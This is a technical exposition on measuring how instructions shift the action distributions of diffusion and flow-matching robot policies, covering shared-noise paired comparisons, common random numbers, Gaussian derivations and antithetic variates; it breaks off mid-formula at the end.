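# Measuring how instructions change the action distributions of diffusion robot policies

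## How a diffusion policy turns an instruction and random noise into actions

A diffusion robot policy is a neural network that produces a robot's movements by refining random noise. Each time it runs, it takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and, in many recent policies, a written instruction. It then draws a table of random numbers and refines them into motor commands over a handful of steps. Because the numbers are new each time, the commands vary even when the inputs are the same. Measuring the instruction's effect therefore requires separating it from this variation.

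Suppose a cup stands on the left of a table and a bowl on the right. An operator types "pick up the cup", and the policy returns commands that would swing the arm left. With the scene unchanged, the operator types "pick up the bowl" and gets commands that would swing it right. Both outputs match their instructions, but a second request for the cup might also have produced a swing to the right. With only one sample per instruction, the operator cannot tell whether the words or the noise caused the difference.

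### From an instruction to a chunk of commands

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are policies that map camera images, the robot's own state and a written instruction to motor commands. Engineers usually build them by taking a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web, and training it further on recorded demonstrations. Some earlier VLAs output movements as discrete tokens, much as a language model outputs words. *SmolVLA* (2025), which introduced a small open VLA, notes that tokens have limits for continuous control. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) instead pairs a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters with a network of 300 million, called the action expert, that generates the movements. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a paper on collecting robot training data, describes this pairing as "now widely reused".

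The action expert produces an action chunk, a table with $H$ rows for the coming time steps and $d$ columns for separate commands, such as joint targets, gripper opening or the speed of a wheeled base. A $\pi_0$ chunk has 50 rows, which is one second of movement at the model's top rate of 50 commands per second. Chunks in NVIDIA's humanoid model have 16 rows (*GR00T N1*, 2025). The robot can stop partway through a chunk and take a new observation. When Luan, Li and colleagues tested $\pi_0$ in simulation (*SnapFlow*, 2026), the robot executed the first 10 of a chunk's 50 rows before the model generated a new one.

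Random noise lets the policy represent several good ways to do the same task. Some demonstrators may steer left around an obstacle and others right, and a policy that averaged the two paths would drive into it. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) presented diffusion as a new way to generate robot behaviour and listed its ability to handle multimodal action distributions, which have several separate peaks, among its main advantages.

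The action expert of $\pi_0$ learns by flow matching, a variant of diffusion. Training starts from a demonstrated chunk $A$, with the observation $o$ (images and robot state) and the instruction $\ell$ that go with it. The training program draws a noise table $\varepsilon$ of the same shape, whose entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and blends the two:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,A + t\,\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

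At $t=0$ the blend is the clean chunk and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. Along this straight line the velocity, the rate of change of $x_t$ with $t$, is $\varepsilon - A$, and the network learns to predict it from the blend:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{A,o,\ell,\varepsilon,t}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, o, \ell) - (\varepsilon - A)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $v_\theta$ for its prediction, again a table of $H$ by $d$ numbers. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared errors over all entries, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the demonstrations, the noise draws and the values of $t$.

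This report puts the actions at time 0 and the noise at time 1, following Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) in *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$*, a study of how the initial noise affects a robot's actions. Other papers put the noise at 0 and the actions at 1, so their target should have the opposite sign. The equations printed in $\pi_0$ and *GR00T N1* use this second convention with the target $\varepsilon - A$, but the forward steps in those papers require $A - \varepsilon$.

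Many combinations of chunk and noise can give the same blend $x_t$, so the network's best prediction is their average velocity. At $t=1$ the blend is pure noise, and the ideal prediction is that noise minus the average demonstrated chunk for the observation and instruction. Generation therefore starts by moving towards the average chunk. It settles on one way of doing the task only in later steps, once the partly denoised chunk is closer to some demonstrations than to others.

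To generate a chunk, the program draws $\varepsilon$, sets $x_1 = \varepsilon$ and applies the following update $K$ times:

$$x_{t-1/K} = x_t - \tfrac{1}{K}\,v_\theta(x_t, t, o, \ell).$$

This is Euler's method for following a velocity field. With $K=10$, the program asks the action expert for a velocity at $t = 1, 0.9, 0.8$ and so on down to $0.1$, and moves a tenth of the predicted velocity each time. The table that remains at $t=0$ is the action chunk. The whole procedure is a function of three inputs,

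$$A = G(\varepsilon;\, o, \ell),$$

with the random input before the semicolon and the inputs an experimenter can choose after it. The step count belongs to the definition of $G$, since the same weights with a different $K$ follow the field more or less accurately and can end at a different chunk.

Noise enters this function only at the start, but the instruction is available at every denoising step and can influence the whole path. How the instruction reaches those steps depends on the architecture. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes two designs. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the successor of $\pi_0$, the action expert shares attention layers with the vision-language model, while GR00T N1.7, a later member of NVIDIA's line, has separate cross-attention layers that read the encoded images and text. In both models, the vision-language part runs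 once per chunk and only the action expert repeats, so an experimenter who wants hundreds of chunks for one observation and one instruction can reuse the encoding. This saves only a limited amount of time because the repeated part is the slow one. *MambaAct* (2026) measured ten denoising steps at 70.1% of the total response time in $\pi_{0.5}$ and 86.4% in SmolVLA.

Under a strong simplification one can write $G$ out in full. Lee and colleagues assume that the demonstrated chunks for a given observation and instruction follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ between time steps, which all command dimensions share. Following the ideal velocity field exactly then gives

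$$G(\varepsilon;\, o, \ell) = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}\varepsilon.$$

The instruction can act only by moving the mean or by changing how strongly the noise comes through.

When the action distribution has several peaks, the effects of the instruction and the noise are harder to separate. In a simplified example, the action chunk is a single number, $-1$ for a reach towards the cup and $+1$ for a reach towards the bowl, and the policy follows instructions poorly. When asked for the cup, it reaches for each object half the time, and when asked for the bowl, it reaches for the bowl 90% of the time. The paths of an exact flow cannot cross in one dimension, so all noise values above some threshold end at the bowl and all values below it end at the cup. The threshold is $0$ under "pick up the cup" and about $-1.28$ under "pick up the bowl", because a standard Gaussian number falls below $-1.28$ 10% of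 the time. Changing the instruction therefore changes the destination of the 40% of noise draws that lie between the thresholds, while the other 60% lead to the same object under either instruction.

### Samplers with one source of chance and with many

Flow matching with Euler steps uses no randomness after the initial noise is drawn, so the same noise, observation, instruction and step count produce the same action chunk, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), a sampling method for ordinary diffusion networks, is also deterministic after the initial draw in its standard form.

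DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models) is the older method and works differently. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy*, give its update rule as Diffusion Policy uses it:

$$A^{k-1} = \alpha_k\left(A^k - \gamma_k\,\epsilon_\theta(o, A^k, k)\right) + \sigma_k z_k, \qquad z_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $A^K$ is the starting noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise still in the chunk at step $k$, and a fixed schedule supplies the coefficients $\alpha_k$, $\gamma_k$ and $\sigma_k$. The last term adds a fresh Gaussian table $z_k$ at each step. The rule doesn't include an instruction; a policy that uses one would take $\ell$ as an input along with $o$. Fixing the starting table doesn't fix the later draws, so the $\varepsilon$ in $G(\varepsilon; o, \ell)$ has to stand for the entire series. Reusing a random seed reproduces the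 series if the program draws its numbers in the same order both times.

$\pi_{0.5}$, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.7 all use deterministic samplers. Luan and colleagues describe $\pi_{0.5}$ and SmolVLA as Euler denoisers that typically take ten steps. For GR00T N1.7, Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* describes a short flow-matching loop, and NVIDIA quotes the model's speed at four steps, the number that *GR00T N1* had already reported to work well. The original Diffusion Policy is stochastic: its abstract mentions "stochastic Langevin dynamics steps", which is how the DDPM rule above behaves. However, a network trained for DDPM can also run under DDIM, so a policy's name doesn't identify its sampler, and a report of any measurement has to include which sampler was used.

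$\pi_{0.5}$ needs one further caution. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi_{0.5}$*, built it to work in two stages. Given "put away the dishes", the model first writes a subtask for itself, for instance "pick up the plate", and the action expert then generates a chunk from the subtask. With $\hat{\ell}$ for the subtask, they factor the model's output as

$$\pi(A, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(A \mid o, \hat{\ell})\;\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell),$$

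where the vertical bar reads "given". In this full system the operator's words reach the actions only through the subtask. Two different instructions that lead to the same subtask give the same distribution of chunks, and if the model samples its text at random, the wording of the subtask becomes a second source of variation that fixing $\varepsilon$ does not remove. An experimenter who writes the text for the action expert directly bypasses all this, and measures something narrower than the response of the two-stage system.

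### The instruction effect

Drawing new noise many times while $o$ and $\ell$ stay fixed yields a distribution of chunks, $\pi(A \mid o, \ell)$. Let $\ell'$ be a counterfactual instruction, meaning a different instruction for the same observation. The instruction effect is the difference between

$$\pi(A \mid o, \ell) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(A \mid o, \ell').$$

The effect of changing the instruction is zero only if the policy's action distributions under the two instructions are identical. Distributions with the same average can still differ. For example, a policy might reach left or right equally often under one instruction and straight ahead under the other. Measuring the effect therefore requires a distance between distributions, which can be estimated using either independent noise or the same noise under both instructions.

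A single comparison between two chunks reveals little, as the imaginary policy with the cup and the bowl shows. Changing the instruction raises the policy's share of reaches for the bowl from 50% to 90%. Yet two chunks sampled independently under "pick up the cup" go to different objects half the time, and so do two chunks sampled independently, one from each instruction ($0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$).

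The instruction effect is a causal quantity because the experimenter sets the instruction independently of the scene. In demonstration data, the two are correlated, since the person who recorded "pick up the cup" was reaching for a cup in front of the camera. If a given scene always comes with the same task, a network can predict the movement from the image without using the text, and its actions will still correlate with the instructions. The experimenter removes this correlation by changing the instruction to $\ell'$ while keeping the image and joint readings the same and drawing the noise independently of the text. $G$ has no other inputs, so any difference between the two action distributions must come from the changed text. Unlike a clinical trial, which has to compare different patients, this experiment can run the same observation through the policy under both instructions, as often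 as the computing budget allows.

Demonstrations offer few comparisons of this kind because a demonstrator carries out one instruction at a time. *GR00T N1* describes creating some for training with video-generation models. The models were fine-tuned on 88 hours of teleoperated demonstrations, then generated 827 hours of video from existing opening frames with new prompts. Some of these videos continue the same frame with a different hand or container.

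The experiment measures the effect of the whole instruction string, not just its meaning. A new instruction may be longer than the old one or contain words that were rare in training, and the network may respond to those differences rather than to the meaning. The result also holds only for the observation tested. Once the robot moves, the two instructions lead to different camera images, so later action chunks differ because of both the text and the images.

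### Influence, size and correctness

Three questions about a changed instruction are easy to confuse: whether it enters the computation at all, how much it changes the actions, and whether it changes them correctly.

Researchers can look for the instruction's influence on the computation inside the network. Wulff and Cangelosi ran $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 on original and corrupted instructions and recorded the action expert's internal activations. They then copied activations from the original run into the corrupted one, layer by layer, to see where this changed the prediction error. Separately, they measured how similar the two runs' activations were. They caution that a change in the internal representation need not affect behaviour. For example, a new word can change the activations in early layers while the movement stays nearly the same.

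The instruction effect is how much the actions change. It doesn't measure how good the actions are, so a policy that knocks over the cup when told to "pick up the bowl" still shows a large effect.

Judging correctness requires a standard from outside the policy. Black and colleagues used two in their household tests of $\pi_{0.5}$. The language-following rate is how often the robot selects the object named in the command, and the success rate is how often it puts that object in the right place. A robot that picks the right object and drops it scores on the first measure only. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, including predictions made under a changed instruction. A larger error then means that the new instruction moved the prediction, but not necessarily towards the instructed action. They therefore claim that instructions causally influence predictions,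 but leave open whether the policy interprets them correctly.

The choice of counterfactual instruction decides which of these questions an experiment can answer. Starting from "pick up the cup on the left", the main kinds are these:

| Kind | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "lift the mug on the left" | Sensitivity to wording when the task stays the same; the right effect is close to zero |
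| Object swap | "pick up the bowl" | Whether the policy goes to the named object when several are in view |
| Reversed direction | "pick up the cup on the right" | Whether spatial words steer the movement |
| Absent object | "pick up the stapler" | Whether the policy carries on with a familiar task when the words no longer fit the scene |
| Empty string | (no text) | What the policy does from images and robot state alone |

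Wulff and Cangelosi used all of these except the object swap, and split the paraphrases into synonyms and more general terms, such as "fruit" for "apple". For absent objects, they used 50 nouns naming things that appear in no scene of LIBERO, the simulated benchmark from which they took their data. Their reversals changed "left" to "right" but did not change the "up" in "pick up", because it gives no direction there. They expected synonyms to have little effect, general terms to have somewhat more, and reversed directions and absent objects to have a large effect.

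A large effect is desirable in some rows of the table and undesirable in others. Under a paraphrase, it suggests that the policy reacts to surface wording. Under an object swap, a large effect is necessary but not sufficient for following the instruction, and an observer can check whether the arm heads for the bowl. The same check works for reversed directions only if the scene has a second cup on the right. Otherwise, the instruction refers to something that isn't there, and, as in the absent-object case, there is no way to complete the task that the actions could be compared with. A large effect is hardest to interpret for the empty string, because deleting the text removes information and also gives the network an input that may be unlike anything in its training. A small effect from the empty string is easier to interpret, since it means the images and the robot's state were enough to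 determine the movement for that observation.

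## Theory: comparing two instructions from the same noise draw

The operator with the cup and the bowl compared two chunks that differed in both instruction and noise. Shared-noise pairing takes the noise out of the comparison. The experimenter draws one noise table $\varepsilon$, generates a chunk from it under each instruction, and subtracts the counterfactual chunk from the original:

$$D(\varepsilon) = G(\varepsilon;\, o, \ell) - G(\varepsilon;\, o, \ell').$$

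This paired difference is again an $H \times d$ table of numbers. A new noise draw usually gives a different table, so the experimenter repeats the procedure and examines the average and spread.

### Common random numbers

Researchers who simulate queues and warehouses call the technique common random numbers. To compare two rules for restocking a warehouse, they run both on the same simulated series of orders, so that neither rule benefits from an easier series. For a robot policy, the two instructions correspond to the restocking rules and the noise table corresponds to the orders. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation*, a 1975 paper, discusses the technique as one of two simple ways to reduce variance.

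To see what the experimenter gains, let $X$ be one number read from the chunk under $\ell$, such as the sideways speed in its first row, and let $Y$ be the same number under $\ell'$. The mean of $X - Y$ is $\mathbb{E}X - \mathbb{E}Y$ however $X$ and $Y$ depend on each other, so pairing leaves the estimated mean difference unbiased. It also leaves the separate distributions of $X$ and $Y$ alone, because $\varepsilon$ is an ordinary Gaussian draw for each instruction taken by itself. As Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *The Method of Common Random Numbers* points out, the method can change only their joint distribution. The variance does depend on the joint distribution:

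$$\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) &= \mathbb{E}\left[\left((X-\mathbb{E}X)-(Y-\mathbb{E}Y)\right)^2\right] \\
&= \operatorname{Var}X + \operatorname{Var}Y - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y).
\end{aligned}$$

Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, observe that the two systems fix the first two terms and that only the covariance is under the experimenter's control. Independent noise sets it to zero. If both variances equal $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is $\rho$, the average over $n$ pairs has variance

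$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Both designs need $2n$ chunks, so the reduction requires no extra chunks. With $\rho = 0.9$, the variance falls to a tenth, so ten pairs are as precise as a hundred independent comparisons, but with $\rho = -0.5$ the variance rises by half. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports simulations of a typical inventory model in which the shared random numbers produced a negative correlation and made the comparison noisier than independent runs.

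For paired chunks, the standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of the $n$ differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The usual formula for two independent samples assumes zero covariance, so it gives an error bar that is too wide when $\rho$ is positive and too narrow when $\rho$ is negative.

Glasserman and Yao trace the success of the method largely to monotonicity and continuity. The role of monotonicity has a short proof. Suppose a single random number $\varepsilon$ drives both outputs, $X = f(\varepsilon)$ and $Y = g(\varepsilon)$, and let $\tilde\varepsilon$ be an independent copy of it. Then

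$$2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(\varepsilon)-f(\tilde\varepsilon))\,(g(\varepsilon)-g(\tilde\varepsilon))\right].$$

If $f$ and $g$ both increase, the two brackets always have the same sign, so the covariance cannot be negative. An exact flow in one dimension is increasing because its paths cannot cross, so pairing never increases the variance of the estimated difference in that case. An action chunk has hundreds of entries, so this argument does not rule out a negative covariance there.

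### The Gaussian case

How much of the noise cancels depends on how the instruction changes the generator. We can calculate this exactly in the Gaussian model of Lee and colleagues, where the ideal flow gives $A = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}\varepsilon$. Their derivation is easiest to follow when the chunk is a single number $A$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

The blend $x_t = (1-t)A + t\varepsilon$ then has mean $(1-t)\mu$ and variance

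$$c_t = (1-t)^2\sigma^2 + t^2.$$

The network's target $\varepsilon - A$ has mean $-\mu$, and its covariance with the blend is $b_t = t - (1-t)\sigma^2$. For Gaussian variables, the best prediction of one from the other is its mean plus a multiple of the other's deviation, and the multiple is the covariance divided by the variance. The ideal velocity is therefore

$$v(x,t) = -\mu + \frac{b_t}{c_t}\,\bigl(x - (1-t)\mu\bigr).$$

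Let $w_t = x_t - (1-t)\mu$ be the deviation from the mean along a generated path. Its rate of change is $(b_t/c_t)\,w_t$. Since $c_t$ changes at the rate $2b_t$, its square root changes at the rate $(b_t/c_t)\sqrt{c_t}$. Both $w_t$ and $\sqrt{c_t}$ therefore change at the same proportional rate, so the ratio $w_t/\sqrt{c_t}$ stays constant. At $t=1$ it equals $\varepsilon$, because $w_1 = \varepsilon$ and $c_1 = 1$. At $t=0$ the variance $c_0$ is $\sigma^2$, so $w_0 = \sigma\varepsilon$ and the finished action is $A = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$. For a whole chunk, the same calculation holds along each eigenvector of $\Sigma$, which gives the matrix formula.

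Now let the policy have mean $\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$ under the original instruction, and $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ under the counterfactual. With $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_2$, subtracting the two chunks gives

$$D(\varepsilon) = \Delta\mu + \left(\Sigma_1^{1/2} - \Sigma_2^{1/2}\right)\varepsilon.$$

If the covariances are equal, the bracket is zero and every draw gives the same paired difference, $\Delta\mu$, so one pair is enough to measure it. If the covariances differ, the paired differences scatter around $\Delta\mu$ by an amount that depends on the difference between their matrix square roots. Noise that affects the action in the same way under both instructions cancels, however large it is.

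Suppose the chunk is one sideways displacement in centimetres, with mean $-1.0$ under "pick up the cup", mean $-0.4$ under "pick up the bowl" and a standard deviation of 2 under both. Changing the instruction from bowl to cup shifts the mean by $-0.6$. If the two chunks are sampled with independent noise, their difference has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$, almost five times the size of the shift, and has the wrong sign 42% of the time. If they share the same noise, their difference is always $-0.6$. For example, $\varepsilon = 1.3$ gives displacements of $1.6$ and $2.2$.

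If the standard deviation under the bowl instruction is 2.5 instead, the paired difference becomes $-0.6 - 0.5\,\varepsilon$. The draw of $1.3$ now gives $1.6$ and $2.85$, a difference of $-1.25$. The variance of the difference is 0.25, compared with $4 + 6.25 = 10.25$ for independent noise, so pairing still reduces the variance by a factor of 41. Even at a correlation of 1, the variance of $X - Y$ can't fall below the square of the difference between the two standard deviations, here $(2.5-2)^2 = 0.25$.

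A real policy takes only a few Euler steps, so it follows the field only approximately. Lee and colleagues show that the ideal chunk is still a linear function of the noise, but with $\Sigma^{1/2}$ replaced by a matrix that depends on the number of steps and on $\Sigma$. If two instructions have equal covariances and use the same number of steps, their matrices are equal and the cancellation is exact, whether that number is four or ten.

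The Gaussian model also contains cases in which pairing harms. Take a chunk of two time steps, with

$$\Sigma_1^{1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2^{1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two commands are positively correlated under the original instruction and negatively correlated under the counterfactual. Ignoring the means, the first command is $\varepsilon_1 + 2\varepsilon_2$ under one instruction and $\varepsilon_1 - 2\varepsilon_2$ under the other. Each has variance 5, so their difference has variance 10 when the noise is independent. When the noise is shared, the difference is $4\varepsilon_2$, which has variance 16. Over both commands, sharing noise reduces the total variance of the differences from 180 to 32. In this model, sharing noise can never increase the total, because the trace of a product of two positive definite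 matrices is positive, but it can increase the variance for an experimenter who reads only one command from the chunk.

### When one draw leads to two different modes

A Gaussian has one peak, but many manipulation scenes allow two different movements. Lee and colleagues extend part of their result to chunks whose motion shape has a distribution with several peaks, provided the chunk's average over time remains Gaussian and independent of that shape. A policy that reaches either left or right violates this condition, because the distribution of its time-averaged sideways command has two peaks.

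The earlier example with $-1$ for the cup and $+1$ for the bowl is such a case. The 40% of draws between the two thresholds, $-1.28$ and $0$, give a paired difference of $-1 - 1 = -2$, and the other 60% give 0. The mean is $-0.8$, which is the correct difference between the average actions, although no single pair has a difference close to that value.

Sharing the noise improves precision only modestly here. The actions have variance 1 under the cup instruction and 0.36 under the bowl instruction, so their difference has variance 1.36 with independent noise. With shared noise the variance is 0.96, which is 29% lower. Other measures of spread may not improve at all. For example, the interquartile range of the difference is 2 in both cases. In one dimension, sharing noise is guaranteed to help a little because the actions keep the order of the noise values. In a full chunk, the choice of object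 could depend on one entry of the noise under one instruction and on a different entry under the other. The two choices would then be independent, and sharing noise would not reduce the variance of the difference in destination.

Both runs start from the same table $\varepsilon$, and an ideal network's first velocity is that noise minus the average chunk for the instruction. After one of $K$ Euler steps, the partly denoised chunks therefore differ by $\Delta\mu/K$ for every $\varepsilon$. For the cup-and-bowl policy with ten steps, this gap is $-0.08$. From the second step on, the network receives different partly denoised chunks as well as different text. Later steps either close the gap, when both runs settle on the same object, or widen it to $-2$. Near a threshold, a very small gap decides the outcome, so continuity matters for common random numbers as well as monotonicity.

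The final difference thus combines the network's direct response to the text with its response to its own earlier output. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCorr-DP*, faced a related problem when they trained a diffusion policy to follow a recorded reference movement. Blending the same $\varepsilon$ with an opening movement and a closing movement produces two different inputs, so the network can identify the movement from the input without using the reference. For part of the training, they therefore built one noisy chunk from the midpoint of the two movements and used it with both references. An experimenter could adapt this method to measure the effect of instructions. Feeding the network the same $x_t$ under both instructions and comparing the velocities would isolate the direct response at that step, but would not show how much of that response remains in the finished chunk.

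### What one paired difference can prove

With a deterministic sampler, shared noise gives a very sensitive test of whether the instruction enters the computation of the actions. Both runs start from the same table. If the policy ignores the text, the network gives the same velocity in both runs, so the next tables are also equal. The same holds at every later step, so $D(\varepsilon)$ is zero for every draw. A single paired difference above the numerical error therefore proves that changing the text changed the actions. There is no need to estimate the sampling noise, because it is identical in both runs.

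A paired difference of zero for one draw is much weaker evidence. In the cup-and-bowl example, 60% of draws end at the same object under both instructions, so an experimenter who tries ten draws still has a 0.6% chance of seeing no change in the destination.

The proof also does not establish the size of the difference. A displacement of a hundredth of a millimetre passes the test, as does a reach for the wrong object, and a longer instruction with the same meaning may pass it too. Nor does a non-zero paired difference show that the two action distributions differ. If the distributions do differ, however, some draws must give different chunks, because a generator that maps every draw to the same chunk under both instructions produces the same distribution for both.

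A simple pair of generators shows why the converse fails. Let the policy return the noise itself under one instruction and its negative under the other:

$$G(\varepsilon;\, o, \ell) = \varepsilon, \qquad G(\varepsilon;\, o, \ell') = -\varepsilon.$$

A standard Gaussian is symmetric about zero, so both instructions produce exactly the same distribution of chunks, and an observer could not tell from the robot's commands which instruction it had received. Yet the paired difference is $2\varepsilon$, which has a root mean square of 2 per entry, compared with $\sqrt2$ for two chunks from independent noise. Pairing therefore makes the instructions look further apart than independent noise would.

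The result depends on whether the experimenter averages the differences before or after taking their size. In this example, the average of the tables $D(\varepsilon)$ is zero, as it should be, but the average of their sizes is large. A mean paired difference that is reliably different from zero establishes an instruction effect, because distributions with different means must differ. The average size of the paired differences gives only an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

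A perfectly trained diffusion policy would not behave like this example. Its velocity field is the average target given the blend, and the distribution of demonstrated chunks fixes that average completely. Two instructions with the same distribution would therefore have the same velocity field and the same generator, and every paired difference would be zero. But trained networks only approximate the ideal field, and the approximation can differ between texts. The example also needs at least two dimensions, where a half-turn takes $\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$. No exact flow can do this in one dimension, because the paths would have to cross. The example is best read as a limit on what paired differences can prove in principle. How closely a given policy's noise effects agree across instructions has to be measured, and Lee and colleagues found considerable agreement.

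### Distributions do not determine the pairs

The example is a case of a general result about causal questions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) studies models that predict the consequences of an action when a hidden disturbance also affects the outcome. Suppose a boat sails on one heading while an unseen current pushes it. The paper uses the term "individual counterfactual" for where the boat would have ended up on another heading in the same current. Recorded voyages can't answer that question because each voyage has only one heading.

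Its simplest illustration uses a number $U$ distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The outcome of one action is $U$, and the outcome of the alternative is $U$ in one version and $1-U$ in the other. Each action's outcome is uniformly distributed in both versions, so data on the separate actions cannot distinguish them. But if the first action led to 0.9, the alternative would have led to 0.9 in the first version and 0.1 in the second. The paper also proves that one can relabel a generative model's noise separately for each action, in any way that preserves the noise distribution, without changing any prediction about either action. This does change the answers to individual counterfactuals. One of the paper's examples is reflecting a centred Gaussian, which maps $\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$.

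The boat's owner can't rerun the current, but an experimenter can rerun a robot policy with the same noise table and observe both chunks of every pair. The paired differences are still hard to interpret, because a current is a physical event that would have been there under either heading, whereas $\varepsilon$ is an internal label that the sampler turns into a movement. Two policies with the same action distribution under every instruction can map these labels to movements differently and so have different paired differences.

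In the cup and bowl example, 40% of draws change destination with the thresholds described above. If the generator reversed the order of the noise values under the second instruction only, 60% would change, even though both distributions would stay the same. The 40% figure therefore depends on the generator and can't be inferred from the policy's rates of reaching for the bowl, which are 50% under the first instruction and 90% under the second.

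The ambiguity disappears in the additive case, which *Counterfactual World Models* treats. There, the outcome is the sum of one term that depends on the action and another that depends on the disturbance. Changing the action then changes the outcome by the same amount in every event, and this amount is the difference between the means. A Gaussian policy with equal covariances has the same form. So when the paired differences barely vary from draw to draw, their common value is also the difference between the mean chunks, and the choice of labels does not affect its interpretation.

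### Running a paired comparison

Setting the same seed may not produce the same noise, because the noise table also depends on how many random numbers the program has already drawn. For example, in the two-stage form of $\pi_{0.5}$, if a program samples the subtask text and the action noise from the same random series, a longer subtask could use more random numbers and so change the action noise. Drawing the noise tables beforehand, storing them, and passing them to the action expert as an input avoids this problem. The stored tables must include any padding columns the model expects beyond the robot's own commands.

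For a stochastic sampler such as DDPM, the two runs must also share every intermediate draw. If they use the same $z_k$, the term $\sigma_k z_k$ in the update rule cancels in the difference between them, whereas independent draws add variance of $2\sigma_k^2$ per entry to that difference at every step. In the experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, variance usually fell most when each source of randomness had its own stream and the systems being compared shared all the streams. A diffusion policy would have separate streams for the starting table, the intermediate draws and any sampled text.

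Each draw for each observation should have its own seed, shared by both instructions. If the whole dataset uses one noise table, the errors no longer average out across observations. In the example with standard deviations of 2 and 2.5, the paired difference contains the term $-0.5\,\varepsilon$. Averaged over 100 such observations, this term has a standard deviation of 0.05 if each observation has its own draw. If they all share one draw, the standard deviation stays at 0.5, the same as for a single observation. Sharing a table across observations is useful when the noise itself is the subject. Lee and colleagues used the same 64 draws for every version of a model they compared, which applies common random numbers to training methods instead of instructions.

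Two identical calls may still return slightly different chunks. Computers round after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which may change on a graphics processor when the batch size or text length changes. Low-precision number formats make the discrepancy larger. The numerical floor is the difference that remains when the experimenter repeats a call with the same observation, instruction and noise. The experimenter should measure it under the conditions of the real comparison, with the chunk in a different position in the batch and the text padded to the length of the counterfactual instruction. When a draw is close to a threshold between two modes, a rounding error can send the arm to the other object. A single repeat may miss such a case, so the repeats should cover many draws and observations.

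A floor far above rounding error usually means there is noise elsewhere in the model. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may still be active. The image processing may crop the camera image at random, or the program may carry information over from the previous call. Such variation appears in the paired differences even for a policy that ignores its instruction. The one-draw proof does not hold until the experimenter has removed this variation or made it identical in both runs.

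### Antithetic pairs

Another technique, antithetic variates, pairs each noise draw $\varepsilon$ with its opposite, $-\varepsilon$, which is equally probable under the same Gaussian distribution. The experimenter generates chunks from both. According to the course notes *Variance Reduction Methods*, Hammersley and Morton introduced the technique in 1956.

Let $S(\varepsilon)$ be the quantity of interest, with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho_a$ be the correlation between $S(\varepsilon)$ and $S(-\varepsilon)$. The average of the two is unbiased and has variance $\sigma^2(1+\rho_a)/2$. Averaging two independent draws would give variance $\sigma^2/2$, so pairing multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1+\rho_a}$. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive this factor in *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* and build their confidence intervals from pair averages, because the two members of a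 pair are not independent.

They found strong negative correlations in every image generator they tested, including text-conditioned ones and, in further experiments, DDPM samplers. They attribute this to the trained networks being approximately odd functions up to a constant, meaning that negating the input roughly negates the output around some centre. For simple image statistics such as brightness and contrast, ordinary sampling would have needed between 3.1 and 136 times as many images for the same precision. For the text-conditioned Stable Diffusion 1.5, the factor was about 19 for brightness and 6 for contrast. In image reconstruction, the factors for two error measures were only 1.3 to 1.8, and they report small gains for scores that are strongly nonlinear in the image.

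Shared-noise pairs and antithetic pairs combine naturally. The experimenter generates four chunks, one for each instruction from $\varepsilon$ and from $-\varepsilon$, and averages the two paired differences. In the Gaussian model,

$$\frac{D(\varepsilon) + D(-\varepsilon)}{2} = \Delta\mu$$

holds exactly, even when the covariances differ. For the cup-and-bowl policy, $D(\varepsilon)$ is $-2$ between $-1.28$ and 0, and $D(-\varepsilon)$ is $-2$ between 0 and $1.28$. Their average is $-1$ for 80% of draws and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.16, compared with 0.48 for the average of two paired differences from independent draws.

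The combination is not always the best choice. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* warns that it creates undesirable negative correlations between the two systems. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ both have variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\rho$ be their correlation on the same draw, and $\rho_c$ the correlation between $X$ on one draw and $Y$ on its opposite. With four chunks, the variance of the estimated difference is

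$$\sigma^2\left[(1+\rho_a) - (\rho+\rho_c)\right].$$

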